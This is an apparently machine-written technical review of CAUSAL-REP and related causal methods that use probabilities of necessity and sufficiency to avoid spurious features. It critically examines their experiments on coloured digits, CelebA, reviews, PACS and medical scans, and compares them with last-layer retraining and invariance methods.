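Contrastive learning and CAUSAL-REP differ most clearly in how they handle a feature such as colour. If the copies are only shifted, every copy of a red digit stays red, and contrastive learning can use colour to tell that digit from green ones. A developer can prevent this by recolouring the copies at random, but has to know in advance that colour is a problem. CAUSAL-REP instead relies on the factor model to absorb colour into C, so the developer doesn't have to identify the spurious feature. If the factor model fails to absorb it, CAUSAL-REP has no other protection.

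The causal interpretation is weaker here than with annotators' labels. A subject's identity is fixed before anyone makes the copies, so it does not depend on their pixels. A copy of image 12 is still a copy of image 12 if we recolour it or erase the digit. If we read the label literally, then, no feature of the image is necessary or sufficient for it. The scores make sense only if we take the label to be the subject an observer would identify from the pixels.

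## Does CAUSAL-REP avoid spurious features in experiments?

Wang and Jordan tested CAUSAL-REP on simulated features, handwritten digits, faces and reviews. When a misleading correlation changed, CAUSAL-REP usually predicted labels better than ordinary training did. Some gains are large, but others are hard to tell from noise. Most comparisons are with weak alternatives.

### Reversing the correlation

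Wang and Jordan check indirectly whether a network has learned a spurious feature such as grass, because nobody can look this up in the network. They learn a representation and a predictor from data in which the spurious feature is correlated with the label, then measure accuracy on data in which that correlation is reversed or absent. They compare such a test set to a "test strip" for spurious features.

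Suppose half of the examples have the label, half have the spurious feature, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. A predictor that uses only the spurious feature is then right on 90% of examples, but on only 10% if the correlation changes to −0.8. A predictor that ignores the spurious feature is equally accurate at both correlations.

Real predictors fall in between, so their accuracy is harder to interpret. A predictor may do badly on the reversed data because it relies on the spurious feature or because it barely recognises the genuine one. An accuracy near 50% can come from guessing or from relying on both features. The test also covers only the correlation that the experimenters changed, so a representation can pass it and still depend on other spurious features.

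### Simulated features and coloured digits

The simplest study has five features, two of which determine a numerical label. Before the simulation adds noise to each feature, any two have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data and 0.5 in the test data. With the noise included, the correlation between a genuine and a spurious feature is about 0.85 in the training data and 0.22 in the test data. CAUSAL-REP explained more of the variation in the test labels than a linear regression on all five features, and came close to a regression on only the two genuine ones.

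It is not clear why the ordinary regression did worse. In Wang and Jordan's formula, the label is a weighted sum of the two genuine features plus noise, so with enough data, linear regression would give the other three features weights near 0 and match the regression that leaves them out. The gap must come from a small training set, whose size the paper does not state, or from some detail that the formula omits.

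The second study uses MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8. In training, most 3s are red and most 8s are green, and in the test set the colours are reversed. Wang and Jordan also flip a random quarter of the labels, so no predictor can be right more than 75% of the time on average. Their factor model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 64 numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. The representation is a two-layer network with 20 outputs. They compare it with the top layer of a network trained directly on the labels and with the autoencoder's 64 numbers.

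The paper's clearest success is its experiment with coloured 3s and 8s. If 95% of 3s are red and 95% of 8s are green, a predictor that uses only colour is right on 72.5% of the training images and 27.5% of the test images. CAUSAL-REP stayed close to the 75% ceiling at every strength of correlation that Wang and Jordan tried. The accuracy of both alternatives fell quickly as the correlation grew, and CAUSAL-REP was more accurate than either once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Its accuracy also changed little as the autoencoder went from using 16 numbers to 256.

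Wang and Jordan's coloured-digit test is easier than the one in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. They describe choosing the colour from the digit, so colour never predicts the label better than shape does, and a network that can reliably identify the digit gains nothing from colour. Their version fits the assumed causal graph better, because the label no longer influences the pixels. Colour is also the kind of feature that a factor model captures most easily.

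### Faces

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no attributes such as "goatee". Wang and Jordan selected 5,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for testing so that the attribute to be predicted was strongly correlated with another attribute in the training set but not in the test set. The table gives the accuracy on the test photographs, with the reported spread in percentage points in brackets.

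| Attribute to predict | Misleading attribute | Correlation, training to test | Ordinary network | Autoencoder | CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched brows | Eye bags | 0.78 to −0.80 | 51.4% (2.9) | 49.9% (1.2) | 53.9% (3.6) |
| Arched brows | Earrings | 0.80 to −0.79 | 50.4% (2.2) | 49.4% (0.8) | 52.1% (2.5) |
| Attractive | Necklace | 0.79 to −0.79 | 50.5% (3.0) | 48.5% (1.8) | 53.7% (2.2) |
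| Black hair | Mouth open | 0.79 to −0.80 | 56.6% (6.0) | 50.5% (1.0) | 59.4% (3.3) |
| Mustache | Black hair | 0.76 to −0.78 | 51.2% (3.7) | 54.0% (0.5) | 52.5% (2.3) |
| Goatee | Male | 0.89 to 0.05 | 56.6% (10.2) | 86.7% (16.5) | 72.8% (7.3) |
| Mustache | Male | 0.89 to 0.09 | 55.5% (9.7) | 85.5% (21.2) | 78.7% (6.6) |

In the first five rows, where the correlation is reversed, CAUSAL-REP beats the ordinary network by an average of 2.3 percentage points. This effect is small, and in four of the five rows the difference is smaller than the spread of either method. CAUSAL-REP is ahead in all five, however, which makes pure chance less likely. Its absolute accuracy is also poor. For arched brows and eye bags, the two attributes agree on only a tenth of the test photographs if they are about equally common. If CAUSAL-REP is right on all of these, it is right on just 49% of the rest, where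 relying on eye bags gives the wrong answer.

The gains in the last two rows are much larger, at 16 and 23 points, but they may have little to do with recognising facial hair. Wang and Jordan note that only men in their sample have goatees or mustaches. If that is also true of the test photographs, a correlation as low as 0.053 means that either hardly anyone has a goatee or nearly everyone is a man. With equal numbers of men and women, only about 0.3% of people would have a goatee, and a program that always answered "no goatee" would be right 99.7% of the time. This could explain why the autoencoder does best here, with a very large spread, although its accuracy is close to 50% in most other rows. Separate accuracies for people with and without goatees would show whether the gains come from recognising facial hair, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

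### Words added to reviews

To test CAUSAL-REP on text, Wang and Jordan labeled Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp reviews positive if they had four or five stars and negative if they had one or two. They added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random to positive training reviews, which gave these words a correlation of about 0.9 with the label. One test set had the same pattern of added words and the other did not. CAUSAL-REP was about equally accurate on both. Logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no labels, did well on the first and much worse on the second.

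CAUSAL-REP avoided the four planted words. They top the list of influential words for logistic regression on all three sites, but none appears in the lists for CAUSAL-REP. However, the test may have favored CAUSAL-REP. If the same reviews received several of the planted words, those words would vary together, and the factor model could absorb them into the common cause C. A single planted word would not create this pattern. Standard text cleaning, which deletes very common words, would also remove every planted word except "also".

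The words CAUSAL-REP selected instead are mixed. For Amazon, one dimension gives most weight to phrases such as "love this camera" and "excellent camera", which plausibly affect a rating. Another consists of "this camera", "camera", "pictures" and similar terms. Adding the word "camera" to a bad review would not make it a good one, so these terms are spurious by Wang and Jordan's definition. The first Tripadvisor dimension includes "front door", "lady" and "yogurt", and another is mostly variants of "front desk". One Yelp dimension contains "if you", "you want" and "your".

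Another Tripadvisor dimension contains "was very helpful", "great location" and "would not recommend". Each dimension here is a weighted average of word counts with non-negative weights, so more of any of these phrases moves the dimension in the same direction. A linear predictor will therefore treat "would not recommend" and "great location" as evidence for the same rating.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, use a stricter standard. They call a word causal in a document if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. In "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", "boring" is causal but "free" is not, although "free" is common in negative book reviews. "Yogurt" and "front door" are much more like "free". They may be correlated with good or bad hotel stays in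 this collection, and a test that removes only the planted words cannot detect that.

### Reviews edited by people

A harder test uses three datasets that Wang and Culotta prepared. IMDB-L contains 1,707 film reviews for training and 488 for testing, IMDB-S splits the reviews into single sentences, and Kindle contains sentences from reviews of e-books. Each has a second test set, in which people edited the texts to reverse their labels. For IMDB, the editors were told to change as little as possible. An edited review might call a film gripping instead of dull but mention the same plot, actors and director. Words that merely accompanied negative reviews therefore appear in positive ones.

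The edits come close to the counterfactual question behind the scores, since they change the decisive words and hold most of the others fixed. Wang and Jordan report these accuracies:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, ordinary test | Logistic regression, edited test | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary test | CAUSAL-REP, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 59.1% | 64.5% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 57.0% | 68.2% | 62.1% |
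| Kindle | 85.0% | 46.8% | 61.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP is more accurate on all three edited sets, by 5 to 10 points. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews falls by only 2.4 points on IMDB-L, but on Kindle it gains 10.4 points on edited reviews and loses 23.2 on ordinary ones. On a mix of edited and ordinary Kindle reviews, CAUSAL-REP would make fewer errors only if more than 69% were edited. The threshold is 75% for IMDB-S and 32% for IMDB-L.

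Wang and Jordan take the similar accuracy on both tests as a sign that the representation is non-spurious. But a program that guessed without reading the text would also score the same on both, at 50%, and CAUSAL-REP's 61.8% and 57.2% on Kindle are not far above that. Much of its stability there comes from discarding information that logistic regression uses, some of which was probably genuine.

A simpler method seems to do better on the same data. Wang and Culotta look for words that are strongly tied to the label and check whether a very similar text without the word has the opposite label. They then replace these words with antonyms, reverse the label, and add the new texts to the training data, so that "free" appears with "interesting" as well as "boring". This raised accuracy on the edited tests by 12 to 25 points over an ordinary classifier. Their method needs a dictionary of antonyms,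 which CAUSAL-REP does not, and the two papers' baselines may differ in detail. Still, Wang and Jordan used these datasets without the added texts and compared CAUSAL-REP only with logistic regression.

### Missing comparisons

The other comparisons are also limited, because none of the experiments includes a method designed to resist spurious correlations, such as *Invariant Risk Minimization* or Group DRO. Group DRO groups examples by label and spurious feature, such as dogs without grass, and keeps shifting the weight in training towards the group with the highest current loss. Some of these methods need group labels or several datasets, and CAUSAL-REP needs neither, so a fair comparison would have to account for this.

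The experiments also compare whole algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of the score. CAUSAL-REP combines the bound on PNS with a factor model and two penalties, and any of these could be responsible for the gains. On coloured digits, for example, the penalty on features that C explains might be enough to remove colour. Training the same network with that penalty but an ordinary accuracy objective would show how much the score adds.

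A direct test would be to train many representations, compute each one's score from the training data, and check whether those with higher scores are more accurate after a shift. Wang and Jordan checked the bounds only on simulated features whose roles they already knew. For learned representations, higher scores may not go with higher accuracy, at least in the linear case, because rewriting the same information can raise the linear score from 1 to 50 without changing a linear predictor's accuracy, as in the example with two nearly identical features.

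The penalty strength λ also matters, and the paper does not explain how λ was chosen for each experiment. Tuning λ on ordinary held-out data tends to favour settings that let in spurious features, because those features improve accuracy on that data. Tuning on shifted data avoids this but uses information that a single dataset does not provide.

### Retraining the last layer

All these tests evaluate a representation together with a predictor, and either can fail without the other. A network may compute both "dog face" and "grass" correctly but give grass too much weight in its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this often happens.

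Their method takes an ordinary trained network and replaces only the last layer, leaving the features unchanged. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every group is equally common, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

One of their benchmarks is Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto photographs of land or water. Only 5% of the training images show a bird against a mismatched background. An ordinary network classified 98.1% of images correctly on average, with the groups weighted as in training, but only 74.9% in its worst group. Training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of Group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. For hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. These CelebA results are not directly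 comparable with those in Wang and Jordan's face study, because this network was larger and pretrained on ImageNet, and the attribute was different.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group test accuracy was only 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds. CAUSAL-REP should in theory discard both bird and background here. Ordinary training kept the bird feature, though prior training on ImageNet may have helped.

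Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the digit almost perfectly from networks trained on coloured MNIST that originally had 0% accuracy on the worst group. The ordinary network in Wang and Jordan's coloured-digit study may well have encoded the digit too. Its accuracy collapsed when the colours were reversed, which shows that the network as a whole relied on colour, but not that its representation lacked information about shape.

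*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same check to methods built for robustness. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. With new last layers, the two networks reached 91.1% and 90%, so Group DRO had mainly improved how the features were weighted, not the features themselves. The choice of network and its pretraining affected the features more than the robustness method did.

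One of Wang and Jordan's experiments tests the representation separately from the predictor. In their study without labels, they colour and shift the digits so that colour and position correlate with the digit, learn a representation, and then train a predictor on labelled images without these correlations. Spurious features don't help this predictor, so low accuracy suggests that the representation has lost information about the digit. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy stayed near the maximum, while contrastive learning with shifted copies became less accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.7. This is better evidence about representations than the other image studies provide, though it comes from a single artificial dataset.

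### Where the blame lies

Later work supports the main finding but limits it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied how common the rare groups were in the original training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining helped substantially only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. The improvement therefore comes mostly from the added information about groups, and it also depends on the network having already learned the genuine feature.

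Sometimes the network has not learned the features it needs, or not in a form that a new last layer can use. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) points out that retraining the last layer measures only what a linear predictor can extract from the existing features. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces some failures to the step in many image networks that averages features over the whole picture, which can mix the object with its background before the last layer receives them. It replaces this step and trains the replacement along with the last layer. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical images, retraining could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious features.

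*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the benefit is available without group labels. Last layers are usually trained with a penalty on squared weights, which favours features that vary more. If a spurious feature varies five times as much as a genuine one, it can move the prediction equally far with a fifth of the weight, and so with one twenty-fifth of the penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by decorrelating the features and rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction.

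Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that whitening helps only if the features that vary most are the spurious ones. CAUSAL-REP relies on a similar assumption when it assigns whatever varies together to C. Whitening takes far less computation and keeps all the features, so it would be a natural baseline for CAUSAL-REP.

Whether including grass in a representation is a problem depends on the user's data. A user with even a small balanced dataset can train the last layer to ignore grass, so the representation only needs to contain the dog's face in an accessible form. Conditional PNS would still give the grass dimension a low score, even though that dimension does no harm in this case. A user with only the original dataset cannot correct the weights this way, so leaving grass out of the representation does protect them. CAUSAL-REP is meant for this second user, but such a user would also find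 it harder to repair the loss of genuine features, as on Kindle.

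## How do later methods use the score to improve accuracy on new kinds of data?

CAUSAL-REP learns from a single dataset. Researchers who want a model to work on new kinds of data often have several datasets, called domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same animals. A common criterion in that setting is invariance, which means keeping a feature if its relation to the label is the same in every training domain. In one version of the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in one domain and 80% in another, while shape agrees with it on 75% in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* is designed to keep shape, because its relation to the label is stable, and drop colour, even though colour predicts the label better.

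### Stable features that are not enough

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* that a feature can be stable across domains and still be a poor guide to the label. Cats have pointed ears in every domain, but so do foxes, so pointed ears are necessary for the label "cat" but not sufficient. Cat legs are sufficient but not necessary, because a photograph may not show them. In the paper's example, cat legs have a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1 and a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.5, while pointed ears have a PS of 0.5 and a PN of 1. Both have a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of 0.5. If the only other animals were foxes, a short muzzle would have a higher PNS, since every cat has one and no fox does.

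The cat-feet example gives only weak support for the score. Yang and colleagues imagine training data in which every cat shows its feet. If no other photo in that data shows cat feet, the feature has a PN and a PS of 1, so the score does not reveal the problem either. If a second domain contains cats with hidden feet, the share of photos without visible cat feet that are labeled "cat" will differ between the domains, and invariance will already reject the feature.

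Pointed ears make a better case for PNS, because cats could make up half of all animals with pointed ears in every domain. But methods based on invariance also train for accuracy, which already favors features that separate cats from foxes. Only experiments can show whether PNS adds anything to invariance and training for accuracy combined.

### The PNS risk

In Yang and colleagues' method, CaSN, two networks process the same image. One computes the representation z, and the other computes a contrasting value z̄, which stands for the feature being off. A linear classifier then produces an output from each. The PNS risk adds two rates:

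PNS risk = P(output from z ≠ y) + P(output from z̄ = y)

The first is the sufficiency term, which is simply the ordinary error rate. The second, the necessity term, is the share of examples on which the output is still right after z̄ replaces z. Suppose the label has two values and the outputs are as follows:

| Output from z | Output from z̄ | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.80 |
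| Right | Right | 0.10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.06 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.04 |

The sufficiency term is 0.10, the necessity term is 0.14, and the risk is 0.24.

These figures describe the model's output, not the counterfactual label, which annotators can't provide because no image corresponds to z̄. If we take the output as the outcome, we can count its PNS directly as the share in the first row, 0.80. Treating 0.80 as the label's PNS again requires assuming exogeneity (nothing confounds the feature and the label) and monotonicity.

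Yang and colleagues add a monotonicity term, the share of examples on which the two outputs are the same (0.16 here). They state that the risk equals this term plus twice the product of the other two terms. This formula holds for a single image, where z and z̄ are independent draws, but not in general for averages over a collection. In the example, it gives 0.188 instead of the correct 0.24. Training uses a valid upper bound, the monotonicity term plus twice the sufficiency term, which is 0.36 here.

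However, the monotonicity term does not measure violations of monotonicity. A violation is a case in the last row, where turning the feature off makes a wrong output right. These cases do not raise the term because the two outputs differ. Only the sufficiency term keeps violations rare.

### Choosing the contrasting value

The score depends on what we compare a feature with. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an animal with large eyes is always a cat, one with medium eyes is a cat half the time, and one with small eyes is never a cat. The PNS of large eyes is 0.5 compared with medium eyes and 1 compared with small ones.

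Wang and Jordan draw the "off" value at random from the population, but CaSN uses the worst case. Its second network learns to find a z̄ that leaves the output unchanged, while the first network and the classifier learn to make the output change. z̄ must be at least δ from z, since otherwise the second network could return a value almost equal to z. This requirement assumes that representations of examples with different labels are always more than δ apart.

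With a linear classifier, there is always a distant value with the same output, because z can move further from the decision boundary. A perfect opponent could therefore always make the necessity requirement fail. What CaSN learns depends on how good its opponent, the second network, becomes. By default, that network's learning rate is a tenth of the first network's.

### What the theory assumes

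Yang and colleagues offer three conditions for exogeneity, each suited to a different causal graph:

- Given z, the rest of the image provides no further information about the label.
- z has the same distribution in every domain.
- z has the same relation to the label in every domain.

They prove that their objective achieves the first condition, and they add a penalty to encourage each of the others. The penalty for the third comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, so invariance reappears here to support an assumption behind PNS.

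None of the three conditions rules out a spurious feature. Suppose that dogs are equally common in every training domain, and that grass appears in every photograph of a dog and in no others. Grass then meets all three conditions. The method enforces a condition weaker than exogeneity, and Yang and colleagues list confounding and labels that cause the image among the cases their framework does not yet cover.

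They also derive a limit on the risk in a new domain:

risk in new domain ≤ B · (M + 2S) + U · (largest possible risk)

M and S are the monotonicity and sufficiency terms in the training domains. B is the largest factor by which any kind of example is more common in the new domain than in training. U is the share of the new domain made up of examples that could not occur in training. In the example above, M + 2S is 0.36, so the risk is at most 0.72 if no kind of example becomes more than twice as common and nothing is new. But if a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches, nearly every example is new, so U is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any risk. The bound is informative when the mix of familiar cases changes, which is an easier problem than the one the method is meant to solve.

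Another theorem bounds the gap between the terms measured on a sample and their true values, but the bound includes a constant that does not shrink as the sample grows.

### Small gains on standard benchmarks

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. VLCS contains 10,729 images from four older collections. Yang and colleagues added their terms to ordinary training and to two multi-domain methods, so readers can see what the terms contribute. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains.

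| Starting method | PACS, original | PACS, with PNS terms | VLCS, original | VLCS, with PNS terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 86.0% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| Invariant Risk Minimization | 83.5% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| MMD, which aligns z across domains | 84.6% | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points on average. The original figures come from earlier work and the new ones from two runs, so differences of this size are hard to distinguish from noise. The largest gains are on PACS sketches, the hardest style for all three starting methods. Accuracy on sketches rose from 76.1% to 80.6% with *Invariant Risk Minimization* and from 76.5% to 80.2% with MMD, but accuracy on art and photographs fell with both methods.

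On coloured digits, CaSN reached 10.3% accuracy in the domain where colour is reversed, compared with 10.2% for *Invariant Risk Minimization* and 10.0% for ordinary training. A predictor that used only colour would score about 10% there, and one that used only shape about 75%, so CaSN relied almost entirely on colour. The experimenters chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the training domains, where colour helps.

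The results were similar on a collection of animal photographs with misleading backgrounds. The PNS terms raised accuracy in the worst group from 8.3% to 9.7%. Sampling all groups equally raised it to 41.1% without the PNS terms and 42.0% with them.

The results are more favourable in simulations, where a single bit determines the label, apart from random flips in 15% of examples. The input also contains two imperfect copies of the bit and some spurious numbers. One copy, which Yang and colleagues call sufficient but unnecessary, is sometimes on when the bit is off. The other, which they call necessary but insufficient, is sometimes off when the bit is on. The learned representation correlated at 0.90 with the bit, about 0.66 with each copy and 0.13 with the spurious numbers, though the last figure rose to 0.37 when the spurious correlation was stronger.

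The method should do this, but training for accuracy would also favour the bit, because it is the best predictor of the label. The simulation is also imprecise about causes. Changing either copy without changing the bit would never change the label, so both copies have a conditional PNS of 0, as Z₂ does in Wang and Jordan's simulation.

### What a representation has to retain

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. They ask which conditions a model must meet to be as accurate as possible in every domain, including unseen ones. They assume that each training domain has unlimited data and that the training domains together cover every value of the features that determine the label.

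They prove that two conditions are necessary. The model must be optimal in every training domain, and its representation must retain everything the image reveals about the invariant features. Being optimal in the training domains becomes sufficient if any one of the following also holds:

- The representation captures the invariant features and nothing else.
- The training domains contain every combination of causal and spurious features, such as dogs and other animals on every background.
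- The model remains optimal after every alteration of the images that leaves the invariant features intact.

A developer with only a few domains cannot check these three conditions. Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods optimize for one of them in ways that undermine the necessary conditions, which would explain why such methods often fail to beat ordinary training.

They define the condition on the representation through mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If f_c(X) stands for the invariant features, a representation f(X) meets the condition when:

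I(f(X); f_c(X)) = I(X; f_c(X))

They call such a representation "invariance-preserving". The idea resembles a sufficient statistic and has little to do with Pearl's sufficiency. The whole image meets this definition because it keeps all the information, and a representation that stores grass alongside a dog's face can meet it too.

The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite choices. In the earlier example of dogs' faces and tails, a representation that stores only the face scores better than one that stores both in separate dimensions, but dropping the tail loses information about dogs whose tail is the only visible part. Vuong and colleagues prove more generally that once a representation has lost information about the invariant features, no classifier built on it can be optimal in every domain.

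They also prove that the most compressed representation that is optimal in the training domains loses such information unless one of the sufficient conditions holds. In their experiment on PACS, making a penalty on retained information 100 times stronger lowered average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%, and accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%. CaSN's objective includes a similar penalty, and Yang and colleagues describe the ideal result as a minimal sufficient statistic. CaSN could therefore lose such information too, although a weak penalty may do little harm.

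Aligning representations across domains can also force errors when the domains have different proportions of each label. Suppose half the photographs in one domain show dogs, but only a tenth do in another. If z has the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses z must label the same fraction of photographs "dog" in each, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 40%. This risk applies to the version of CaSN that aligns z across domains.

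Vuong and colleagues' method, which aligns only examples with similar predicted labels, averaged 64.6% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. The gain came mainly from two of the five, and on VLCS the method was slightly worse than ordinary training. Averaging a network's weights during training, a technique called SWAD, helped more and reached 66.9% by itself. Vuong and colleagues suggest that this averaging retains more information about the invariant features, but higher accuracy does not establish that explanation.

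### Swapping segments between images

CaSN scores a representation as a whole, while Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, score its parts. They point out that a single dimension has no fixed meaning, because one can mix the dimensions and adjust the classifier without changing the outputs. They therefore work with segments, which are blocks of several dimensions, and require each segment to capture the same thing in every domain. Their method has four steps.

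1. Train a network to turn each image into a fixed number of segments, along with a generator that can rebuild the image from them. Alternatively, divide up the features of an existing network.
2. Train a classifier on all the segments.
3. Test each segment by swapping. For necessity, replace it with the same segment from other training images. For sufficiency, keep it and replace all the others.
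4. Rank the segments, keep the best few, and train a new classifier on those.

A segment's PNS is the share of images for which the original output is right, the output after the necessity swap is wrong, and the output after the sufficiency swap is right. Because the outcome is the classifier's own output, the program can observe it for all three versions of an image and doesn't need to assume exogeneity or monotonicity. But if the classifier relies on grass, a segment that captures grass can score highly. Cheng and Li guard against this by using each segment's worst results across the training domains, which helps if grass is more useful in some domains than in others.

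Unlike this PNS, the formula that ranks the segments sums three penalties: one for errors after the sufficiency swap, one for outputs that stay right after the necessity swap, and one for outputs that change after the necessity swap. The last two work against each other. In a single domain where the classifier is always right at first, they equal q and λ(1 − q), where q is the share of outputs that stay right after the necessity swap and λ is an adjustable weight. If λ is 1, they add up to 1 for every segment, so necessity has no influence on the ranking. If λ is larger, the formula ranks unnecessary segments higher. The paper calls the stability measure behind the third penalty optional.

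Cheng and Li also give a theorem that causal segments rank above spurious ones. The theorem assumes that the segments already separate causal from spurious features, which is the hardest part of the task.

The reported gains are much larger than CaSN's. On MNIST, models trained on clean, noisy, blurred and contrast-altered digits were tested on rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned ones. Keeping three segments gave an average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 73.0% for CaSN with the invariance penalty and 57.9% for ordinary training. On inverted digits it reached 85.4%, while no other method exceeded 42%. On PACS, with two styles for training and two for testing, average accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 85.7% for CaSN and 83.5% for ordinary training. The method was best on five of the six ways of dividing the styles, although the paper states that it was best on all six.

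It is unclear how much the ranking contributed to the gain. Keeping two, three or four segments gave almost the same accuracy on MNIST (87.3%, 87.4% and 86.9%), and the paper does not compare these results with keeping three segments chosen at random. Much of the gain could come from the network that produces the segments. The paper does not name the network used on PACS, so the gain there could also come from better pretraining.

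### Several kinds of input at once

A hospital may take four types of MRI scan of a brain tumour, but some patients will lack one or more. If each type of scan yielded features that were both necessary and sufficient, a model could handle missing scans better. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) pursue this idea in *Seeking Necessary and Sufficient Information from Multimodal Medical Data*. They argue that interactions between types of input, or modalities, can introduce confounding, so exogeneity fails for the representation as a whole.

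The method splits each scan's representation into a part shared by all scan types and a part specific to one type. Exogeneity of the shared part follows from the assumed causal graph. For the specific part, the method approximates exogeneity by training a discriminator to predict the scan type while training the main network to prevent it from doing so.

Hiding the scan type may not address the real problem. A confounder must affect the label by some route other than the feature, but all of a patient's scans have the same label, whatever their type. The hospital is a more likely confounder, if one hospital has an unusual scanner and also treats larger tumours. Hiding the scan type would not remove that link between scanner and tumour size.

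A second network produces the contrasting value by learning features that lead the predictor to a randomly chosen wrong label, whereas CaSN's second network is trained to keep the output unchanged. Chen and colleagues' necessity requirement is much easier to meet, because their second network can learn values that the predictor associates with a wrong label, whatever the main features capture. A penalty that multiplies the two losses encourages monotonicity.

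They added these terms to two existing methods and tested them on BraTS2020, a collection of 369 tumour cases. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and annotated regions coincide. Averaged over three tumour regions and all 15 combinations of available scans, the score rose from 74.21 to 74.30 for the first method and from 76.15 to 76.55 for the second. For the first method, 22 of the 45 results improved, 21 got worse and two did not change, as one would expect if the added terms had no effect. The evidence is stronger for the second method, with gains of up to 2.6 points, though some of its results also fell.

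*Seeking the Necessary and Sufficient Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the approach. It raised accuracy at telling positive from negative sentiment in video clips from 79.0% to 79.8%, or about five more clips classified correctly out of 686.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Causal Complete Cause of Multi-Modal Representation Learning*, claim to need neither exogeneity nor monotonicity. They use an instrumental variable V, which should influence the causal features, be independent of the spurious ones, and affect the label only through the causal features. Their formula for PNS is:

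∫ [P(Y = y | Z = z, V) − P(Y = y | Z = z̄, V)] · P(V) dV

But they also require that V add almost nothing about the label once Z is known. V then drops out, leaving P(Y = y | Z = z) − P(Y = y | Z = z̄), the usual formula under exogeneity and monotonicity. In Wang and Jordan's simulation with flipped labels, this formula gives 0.6, although the exact PNS is 0.8. The method also computes V from the same inputs as Z, using a rule that favours agreement between modalities. But modalities can agree about a spurious feature, as when a photograph shows grass and its caption mentions a lawn.

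The reported gains are nevertheless large. One existing method's accuracy at recognising indoor scenes rose from 70.1% to 77.6%. Since the theory still relies on the two assumptions, these gains need another explanation, such as making the modalities agree.

*Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with graphs, such as networks of people and their connections. Its method combines a network that generates the hardest contrasting values with a discriminator that helps remove information about sensitive attributes such as gender and race.

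### Classes that arrive one after another

Some models have to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. A common approach freezes the existing network and adds a new branch for each batch of classes. However, a branch may learn only the features that separate the classes seen so far. If beak colour separates the first ten species of bird, the branch may ignore wing pattern, and it cannot learn wing pattern later when a species with the same beak colour arrives.

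*Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses PNS to make new branches learn more. For each example, the method finds the most similar competing class and shifts the example's features slightly towards it. The training loss then penalises a wrong output from the original features and a right output from the shifted ones. The method does this once among the current classes and again between old and new classes, where it keeps the features from the old branches fixed and shifts only those from the new branch, much as conditional PNS varies one dimension while holding the others fixed.

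Zhang and colleagues treat the two assumptions more carefully than the other papers. They define PNS for the model's output and change the features directly, so they do not need exogeneity. They also prove that the share of examples that violate monotonicity is at most half the PNS risk. In the table of outputs from z and z̄ above, the risk is 0.24, so the share of violations can be at most 0.12, and it is 0.04. The difference between the two accuracies is 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76, and adding the share of violations gives the exact PNS of 0.80.

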